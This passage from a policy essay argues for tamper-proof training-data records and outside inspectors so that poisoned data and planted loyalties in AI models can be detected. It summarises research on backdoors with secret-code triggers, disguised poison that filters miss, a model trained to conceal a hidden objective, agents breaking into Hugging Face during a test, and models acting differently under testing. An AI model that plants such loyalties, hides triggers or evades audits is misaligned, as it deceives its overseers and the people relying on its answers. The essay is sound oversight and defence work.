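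An investigator who suspects a particular kind of favouritism can make that comparison. Suppose the ministry worries that its model favours a certain foreign state. The investigator collects every training answer about that state and finds 600, including the 200 slanted ones, which now make up a third of the answers collected instead of about one in 185. An AI model can rate how favourable each answer is, and the investigator can compare the ratings with those for a similar country. If one writer at the Virginia supplier wrote most of the unusually favourable answers, the provenance record would show that too.

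Semantic search is useful for collecting the answers. It converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A search for "sanctions" can therefore find a passage about "trade restrictions", which a word-for-word tool such as OLMoTrace would miss.

The investigator still has to guess who benefits from the poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne think the guessing may be manageable because there may not be many catastrophic behaviours to look for, but they consider it an open question whether a search can reliably find the responsible data. A government could start with a list of 50 states, companies and politicians and search for each.

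Testing the finished model against the same list would take much more work. Lamerton and Roger suggest trying every combination of possible beneficiary and activating condition, with about 20 automated audits for each. Fifty beneficiaries and 50 conditions would require 50,000 audits, and the researchers consider such an exhaustive search too expensive. A search of the training data could help by identifying the beneficiary. In the researchers' simpler tests, auditors who knew which politician the model favoured detected the loyalty in up to 17% of attempts, while those who did not know never detected it, even when they knew what activated it.

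### Tracing an answer back to its data

If a model has already given a suspicious answer, investigators can try data attribution, which estimates how much each training document contributed to that answer. The most direct method is to retrain the model without one document and see whether the answer changes, but repeating this for billions of documents is impractical.

A cheaper method uses gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model, that describes how the model's error on a text would change if that weight increased slightly. In the simplest form of training, an update on a document moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error on that document. The same update also changes the model's error on the suspicious answer:

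reduction in error on the answer ≈ learning rate × (answer's gradient · document's gradient)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Suppose a toy model has two weights and the suspicious answer has the gradient (2, −1). A document with the gradient (3, −1) gives 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−1) = 7, so training on it made the answer more likely. A document with the gradient (1, 2) gives 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0, so it had almost no effect.

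Investigators can calculate a training document's gradient only if the vendor kept the right records. They need the document's text, since a hash is not enough, and a checkpoint from around the time the model learned from it, because gradients change as the weights change. Calculating gradients for every document would take about as much computing power as repeating the training, so investigators would first use a search to select a few thousand candidates.

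Data attribution only estimates which documents influenced an answer, and an opinion in a model's output may come from many documents that each had a tiny effect. The method also has to start from a suspicious answer, so it can't trace a backdoor that has never been triggered. Banerjee and Aarne include data attribution among the available tools but give no figures for how often it finds the right documents. A government should test it on models trained with known poisoned documents before treating a high score as evidence against a supplier.

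### What auditors gain from seeing the data

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a hidden objective in a model. The researchers taught a version of Claude about 52 invented biases in its reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They trained it to exploit these biases regardless of what users wanted, and to conceal this.

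Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, and it failed. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that most outside auditors have only the access the fourth team had.

The experiment is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but it cannot show how much the data contributed, because each team had either both the data and the weights or neither. The successful teams could also use methods that needed no data. One was to make the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply, since it had learned not to reveal the secret only in the assistant's replies.

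In a follow-up study, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent attempted the same task with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and examining its internal workings. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and a system that combined many agents' findings succeeded 42% of the time. The researchers found that semantic search of the training data and the tools for examining the model's internal workings were both key to success. Search is most useful when the training text describes the hidden behaviour openly, as it did here, and a careful attacker would avoid describing it that way.

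Auditors can make some progress without the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator 13 different sets of tools, none of which searched that data. It identified the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with the best tool. It did much worse on models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour than on models trained on descriptions of it. Unlike a government, the investigator was allowed ten guesses per model and was told that every model had a hidden behaviour.

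In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replica of Anthropic's secretive model along with datasets. Another group could now assess the value of the weights and the data separately by giving each to a different team.

In a separate study, *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured the value of fine-tuning data on its own. They asked an AI auditor to judge 13 fine-tuned models: eight from attacks meant to remove a model's safeguards and five from ordinary fine-tuning. All the poisoned datasets could pass standard content moderation because each example looked harmless by itself. The auditor examined every model 20 times with each set of tools. The table gives the share of audits that caught an attack, at two false-alarm rates.

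| What the auditor could use | Attacks caught, 5% false alarms | Attacks caught, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 6.9% | 1.4% |
| A standard safety test | 29.4% | 19.4% |
| The training data | 43.1% | 23.1% |
| The training data and questions to both models | 40.4% | 20.3% |
| All tools | 60.1% | 56.2% |

At the 5% rate, having only the training data was about six times as useful as only being able to question the model. The data often showed the auditor what to ask. In one attack, the model gave dangerous answers only to questions written in a secret code. The auditor worked out the code from three training examples and used it to question the model. Without the data, the auditor would have had to guess that a code existed.

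The exact percentages are uncertain because each set of tools was tested in only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% rate means one false alarm. The hypothetical attackers were also customers of a fine-tuning service, not vendor employees planting a loyalty. But an insider's trigger phrase would leave the same kind of clue in the data, and these results are the best evidence here that a government should ask for the data as well as access to the model.

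Reading a few examples was not always enough to detect poisoned data. In one attack, only 1% of the data was harmful, and the auditor usually missed it until a second AI model summarised the whole dataset in sections. The 200 slanted answers would make up about half that share. The hardest attack to catch used subliminal learning.

### Disguised poison and the case for tracking

Poisoned data can be disguised, which is the strongest reason to doubt that records can expose an attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced poisoned data that filters missed even when the defenders knew the poisoning method. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique that detects this kind of poison. They also warn that a model can acquire a backdoor from examples that contain neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Searching the data for either would then find nothing.

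Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, nevertheless argues that a company that tracks all its training data has a strong advantage over an attacker. He compares two defences. In both, the company audits the finished model and prevents anyone from swapping it for another, but in the second it also keeps a tamper-proof record of all the data used in training. He expects the first to prove inadequate eventually and would accept it only as a temporary measure.

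Without tracking, an insider can add whatever data works best, including thousands of blatant examples, and auditors must then search for an unknown password with no clues. Tracking forces the insider to use data that can pass a filter, and it leaves a copy that auditors can study. Disguising data well enough to get past both the filter and the auditors is harder than writing blatant examples, and may limit what the insider can teach the model.

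Davidson presents this as a rough judgment and proposes experiments to test it. The attackers in these experiments could insert large amounts of data, practise against the company's filters and examine the model halfway through training. If they succeeded, the researchers would look for the cheapest extra protection that stopped them.

The results on disguised data are strong evidence against relying on filters, but weaker evidence against Davidson's whole defence, which also includes auditing the model. Draganov and colleagues recommend adding audits after training and methods that examine the model's internals. Egler and colleagues' results suggest that such audits work better when the auditor has the data, although having it helped least against the best-disguised attack.

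Souly and colleagues point out that timing also favours the defender, because an attacker has to choose the poisoned data before training, while the defender can examine both the data and the model afterwards. A vendor that keeps its data can check it again in 2028 with methods that nobody had in 2026. This advantage is smaller if the government has already used the model to write briefings for two years, and it is lost if the vendor has deleted the data.

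### Four ways the poison could get in

The table applies this evidence to the ministry's model. The second row assumes that whoever reads the data wants to find the problem. If the vendor's leaders ordered the slanted answers, their staff might recognise them immediately and say nothing, so someone outside the company would have to read the data.

| Case | What the record contains | Would a reader notice? | Best chance of detection |
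|---|---|---|---|
| **Unlogged:** an administrator trains the model on 200 slanted answers and leaves them out of the log | Nothing about the answers | No | Replaying all of the fine-tuning, which would show that something is missing but not what it said |
| **Logged and legible:** a supplier's employee writes answers that plainly favour one state | The full text, the writer's code and the supplier | Probably, if somebody checks all 37,000 pairs or searches for that state | An AI model rates every pair, and people read the ones it flags |
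| **Logged and disguised:** a model with a hidden loyalty writes harmless-looking exercises | The full text and the name of the model that wrote it | Almost certainly not from the text | Audits of the finished model, and a search for the other model's name if somebody later exposes it |
| **From the public web:** an attacker buys the think tank's lapsed domain and posts the sanctions article | The article, its address and the time of collection | Very unlikely among billions of pages | A tip about the domain, followed by a search of the record and tests of the model on sanctions |

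## Who holds the records, who may read them, and what they are used for

A tip about a bad supplier or a lapsed domain may arrive long after a government has started using a model. Training records can then help investigators find out which models used the bad data, how it changed them, who let it in and what to withdraw, but only if someone kept the records and the right people can read them. The vendor can hold most of the data as long as outsiders hold the log's roots and an independent inspector has a right to see the records behind them. Neither the vendor nor the government of the day should be able to dismiss that inspector.

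### A supplier found compromised after nine months

Suppose a vendor delivers the ministry's model in February, after fine-tuning it on the 37,000 foreign-policy pairs. In November police arrest one of the Virginia supplier's writers, who had taken money from a foreign state to slant answers in its favour. The vendor has released eight models since it bought the pairs.

With good records, the vendor starts by searching its manifests for the file's hash. It finds that two of the eight models, the ministry's and one made for a bank, trained on the pairs. It then searches the ancestry records and finds a third, newer model, which trained on 60,000 answers written by the ministry's model.

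The supplier's writer codes show that the arrested writer produced 910 of the pairs. One reviewer reads those in about two working days and finds 200 answers that favour the foreign state, most of them about sanctions.

To learn whether those answers changed the model, investigators compare the checkpoints from just before and just after fine-tuning. They ask both the same 500 questions about sanctions on the foreign state, and another 500 about a similar country. Suppose the share of answers that recommend easing sanctions rises from 18% to 31% for the foreign state, and from 18% to 19% for the other country. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points, so the 13-point rise is probably real. But the other 36,090 pairs might have caused it, so the investigators repeat the fine-tuning without the writer's pairs, which takes only a few hours. If the figure falls to 19%,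 the writer's pairs almost certainly caused the rise.

This comparison would miss a backdoor unless one of the questions contained the trigger. But the investigators have the 910 pairs, so they can search them for odd recurring phrases and try those phrases on the model.

The approval log shows that the delivery was accepted from one manager's account without the second signature the vendor's rules required. The missing signature could be due to carelessness or something worse, and somebody else may have used the account, so investigators still have to interview people.

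The ministry can stop using the model for sanctions work on the first day and switch to the retrained version once it passes tests. It also has to review nine months of briefings. It can't identify those briefings from the vendor's training records, so it needs its own log of what the model wrote. If 260 of the 4,000 briefings in the log concerned the foreign state, staff can reread those first.

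Now suppose the vendor kept only an invoice, which shows that it bought some pairs but not which of the eight models used them. The supplier offers a copy of the file, but the vendor has no hash to check it against. The checkpoint from before fine-tuning is gone. Investigators can still query the finished models, but Egler and colleagues' AI auditor rarely caught an attack that way. The ministry must either withdraw every model the vendor sold it or keep using them without knowing which are affected.

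Banerjee and Aarne imagine a much worse case, set in 2028. Chinese intelligence poisons a popular coding agent, and the developer discovers this nine months after release. Governments and companies then have to rewrite huge amounts of software because they can't tell safe code from poisoned code. Training records might reveal the trigger, which would show whose code was most at risk. Finding the flawed code would still require a record of what the agent had written and where.

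### What investigators have asked for

Investigators of real incidents want much the same material. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, then proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers would run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour. For deeper investigations, METR suggested removing parts of the training data to see what difference they made, as in the test without the writer's pairs. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

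Public incident reports are a poor substitute for access to the records themselves. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that existing reporting processes rely largely on public information and omit the sensitive records investigators need to find causes.

### Whether records deter anyone

A writer who knows that every answer carries a permanent code may refuse a bribe to poison the model. How strongly the code deters people depends on the attacker. An employee risks prison, at least in some cases. Banerjee and Aarne note that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Otherwise, prosecutors would probably have to use the main federal computer-crime law, and as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether it covers an employee who poisons a model using legitimate access.

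A foreign state has less to fear from the courts, but exposure can damage its diplomatic relations and provoke retaliation. A record makes exposure more likely if it leads to a paid writer, but adds little to that risk if it leads only to a think tank's lapsed domain that was bought under a false name. A chief executive who expects to run any internal inquiry has no reason to worry about records that only the company holds.

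Attackers may also respond to logging by using a colleague's account. A vendor that wants its log to deter them should require a physical security key for each approval, so that a stolen password isn't enough to frame the colleague.

### How long to keep data and checkpoints

A vendor may train later models on an earlier model's answers, and a ministry may act on a model's advice for years, so nine months of storage would be far too short. A reasonable contract would require the vendor to keep the records until the model and all its known descendants are no longer in government use, and then for another five years, the usual time limit for federal prosecutions in the United States.

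The exact training text, the log, the judges' instructions and the reinforcement-learning attempts should all be kept that long. The vendor can delete most checkpoints once any replay audit is over, but should keep those from the start and end of each stage. At the storage price used earlier, keeping a 100-trillion-token corpus for ten years would cost about $960,000. Ten full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would add about $336,000.

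Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that accepts each file once and lets nobody change it, with copies in several places and regular checks of the hashes. Privacy law complicates this, because people in the European Union can ask companies to erase their personal data. In response, the vendor could delete the text and the random value it added before hashing. The hash would remain, so the log's tree would still be consistent, but nobody could use it to confirm a guess about the deleted text.

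A dishonest vendor could use the procedure for deleting records to destroy evidence, so vendors should log every deletion with a reason. An outsider should also examine the material before any large deletion.

### Four places to keep the records

The table compares four ways to hold the records. The vendor could leave a dataset out of the log under any of them, because the records start with the vendor.

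| Arrangement | What outsiders can see | How the vendor could cheat | How others could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor keeps the data and gives the buyer signed roots | Hashes only | Refuse to open the data later, or claim to have lost it | Hardly at all, since they have nothing to misuse |
| Inspection on the vendor's premises | Whatever the inspectors open | Delay the inspectors, or give them a search tool that hides results | An inspector could sell secrets or take a bribe |
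| Deposit with a third party | Nothing until somebody unlocks the copy, if the vendor encrypts it | Deposit the wrong files | The depositary could lose the copy, or key holders could unlock it improperly |
| Full delivery to the government | Everything | Deliver a cleaned-up copy | Officials could leak the data, read users' chats or use what they learn to pressure the vendor |

Signed roots are easy to produce and reveal almost nothing about the data behind them, but they are useful only if the ministry has a contractual right to see that data. Even then, a ministry that depends on the model may hesitate to punish a vendor that refuses to show it.

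Inspectors on the vendor's premises should bring their own copy of the roots and their own hashing program, to confirm that the files they are shown are the ones that were logged. They can test the vendor's search tool by choosing documents at random and checking that the tool finds them. They will probably need an AI model to read so much text, and it should come from another company, since the vendor's model could have the loyalty they are looking for.

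A deposit is safest if nobody except the vendor can unlock it alone. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to arrange this. Suppose the key is the number 7. The vendor picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It keeps the point (1, 10), gives (2, 13) to the ministry and gives (3, 16) to a court. Any two of these points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. One point alone doesn't reveal the key, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems apply the same principle with very large numbers and a different kind of arithmetic. If the ministry and the court both support an investigation, the vendor can't block it, but the ministry can't browse the data by itself. When the copy arrives, the holders should open a few randomly chosen files and compare their hashes with the log, in case the vendor has deposited junk.

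Full delivery makes sense for small datasets that a vendor prepares for one customer, so the ministry should receive the 37,000 pairs. It has much less reason to hold the whole pretraining corpus, which may contain users' chats and would attract spies. Inspection backed by an encrypted deposit seems the best compromise for the corpus, because the inspectors can read what they need and the vendor can't destroy the only copy.

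### Reasons for secrecy

Vendors' main objection to outside readers is that their training methods are trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because training information is commercially sensitive and partly because other details could help malicious actors. Anthropic's answer is to let a few evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

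The public may learn very little about the evidence behind an assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state where they rested on redacted material. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on judgments whose basis is hidden. Her objection is strongest where the public has to take an evaluator's word. It applies less to a ministry, which can send its own cleared staff to read unpublished evidence.

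Copyright is harder to deal with, because an inspector who has read the corpus might have to testify when an author sues the vendor. A law could forbid inspectors to share what they saw in such cases, but it would also protect companies that had copied books illegally. Vendors can't safely delete their records to avoid this, because courts expect companies to preserve evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit.

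Inspectors' searches should be limited when the training data includes personal data. Users who let Anthropic train on their chats did not thereby agree to let a government read them. Inspectors could run their software on the vendor's machines and see only the matching passages, with names replaced. A search for a foreign state's name could still turn up someone's private political opinions, so a judge or another independent official should approve any search of users' chats.

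Vendors also have good reason to hide how their filters work from potential attackers, but inspectors can manage without most of these details. They can check that a filter's hash has not changed without authorisation, and feed it poisoned samples to see what it catches. Secrecy inside the company also has drawbacks. Dividing knowledge of the filters among teams may make the filters worse and concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole pipeline, as Banerjee and Aarne concede, and one of those people could be the attacker.

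### When the government is the problem

An official who can read a vendor's training data can see which examples shape the model's answers about the official's opponents, and can ask for changes. The Foundation for American Innovation calls evaluation "dual-use" because the access that lets a government check a model for hidden loyalties also lets it influence the model.

The foundation is concerned about models that are loyal to the US executive branch. It doesn't object to the executive testing models for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, since the executive has good reason to find those. It argues that the institutions now able to evaluate frontier models for the government all belong to the executive branch, and that their evaluations are classified. The vendors also want the executive's business. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier companies, each worth up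 to $200 million.

The foundation's example of such pressure is the Biden administration's effort to make social media companies remove posts it considered misinformation. Two lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it never decided whether the pressure was lawful.

The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In another version of the essay, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman also suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. The evaluator would have legal authority to test government models and the commercial models that officials use. It would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. Since Congress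 moves slowly, they want independent researchers to start testing commercial models now. If testing becomes normal, a later decision to shut evaluators out will be easier to notice.

The argument about incentives is convincing, but Congress has partisan incentives too. A majority party might not want to find a loyalty that helps its president, and might like a model that favours its own leaders. GAO has some protection because its head serves a 15-year term and the president can't dismiss them. Requiring that both parties' leaders receive every report would also help.

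The body's powers would also be limited. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't give executive powers to an officer it can remove. A congressional evaluator could therefore inspect a model and publish a warning, but probably couldn't block a contract. For classified systems, the evaluator would depend on agencies to give its staff access.

The foundation's proposal is weakest on access to training data. The foundation mainly asks for authority to test models, although it cites Anthropic's auditing experiment as evidence that auditors need more than that. It also suggests that vendors would welcome the evaluator, because they could truthfully tell an official that nobody could insert a loyalty into a model without detection. No auditor can promise that yet, since Egler and colleagues' AI auditor missed many attacks even with the training data and every other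 tool. Congress should give the evaluator a right to read training records, including any request from an official to change the data.

### When the vendor's leaders are the problem

A chief executive who controls both the pipeline and the log can have slanted data approved through the normal process, or order an administrator to leave it out of the log. Records then help only to the extent that the executive needs other people's cooperation.

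Banerjee and Aarne would require more than one approver for changes to datasets, changes to filters, and the release of a model. They also want an independent check that the released model is the approved one. This separation of duties works well against an ordinary employee but less well against a chief executive, because approvers who all answer to one boss may behave like a single approver. At least one signature should come from someone the executive can't dismiss, such as an outside witness or an inspector. The executive also shouldn't be able to obtain the log's signing key while acting alone.

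If outsiders hold the log's root hashes, leaders who want false records would have to falsify them from the start. That usually means involving more people, any of whom could reveal it.

Records and whistleblowers make each other more useful. Suppose an engineer reports that a vice-president had an unlisted file added to a training run on 12 June. An auditor who knows the date could replay a few intervals instead of most of the run. If the file is in the log under a false description, the engineer can give the inspector its hash without revealing any trade secrets.

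US law forbids defence contractors to punish employees for reporting a violation of law related to a contract. If contracts required complete training records, an employee who reported a hidden dataset would have a better claim to this protection. But the protection only helps if an employee knows about the violation, and in Forethought's scenario of a company staffed by obedient AI systems, no employee would be left to report it. A vendor that automates its research should therefore send logs of its AI agents' actions to machines its leaders don't control.

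Outside testing also remains necessary when the company's records are false. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen as one of several companies that show the danger of unaccountable leaders. Its cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, and researchers helped uncover the fraud by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

### What embedded assessors can see

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, partly because a model in use inside the company might already have poisoned its successor. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful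 Check On Anthropic?*, 2026).

Six METR employees now have company equipment, workspace and internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions. Under earlier terms it could veto a review, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's written report. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review but a great deal from METR's later assessment, which suggests that evaluators with more access can expect to publish a smaller share of what they see.

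OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) list "training and evaluation data" among the things assessors may receive, depending on what each evaluation needs.

| Assessor | Training material within reach | Purpose |
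|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access; Amodei's pledge extends to training pipelines | Assess risks from the company's models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data, and records of interventions in training | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and attempts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Find misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed |
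| Transluce at OpenAI | Many transcripts from training and evaluation runs | Judge OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training |

Some outsiders can therefore already see training data, which weakens the claim that vendors could never allow it. But this access falls far short of what a government would need to investigate a planted loyalty. OpenAI decides what is relevant, and a company with something to hide could use that power to leave out the crucial dataset. Transluce may ask for more and can publicly report what OpenAI refused. The assessors are also mainly looking for models that misbehave on their own, rather than for a loyalty that someone at the company deliberately planted. Even Amodei's broader pledge does not clearly include a right to search a whole corpus.

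The engagements are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December and says the access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from that promise.

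Under the publication rules, which matter for whistleblowers, Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. An assessor with access to training records can use them to try to establish the employee's account without OpenAI's confirmation. Transluce will also give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the company's managers won't be the only ones to read them.

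Gyges argues that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw access at any time. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models. Refusing payment addresses the worry about money, but METR still depends on companies for access, and a company may deny further access to an evaluator that offends it.

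Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but METR, unlike bank supervisors, has no legal powers. A government buying a model can partly make up for this through its contract. The contract could name inspectors whom the vendor can't remove without independent approval, let them choose which training data to examine, and make continued payment depend on their access.
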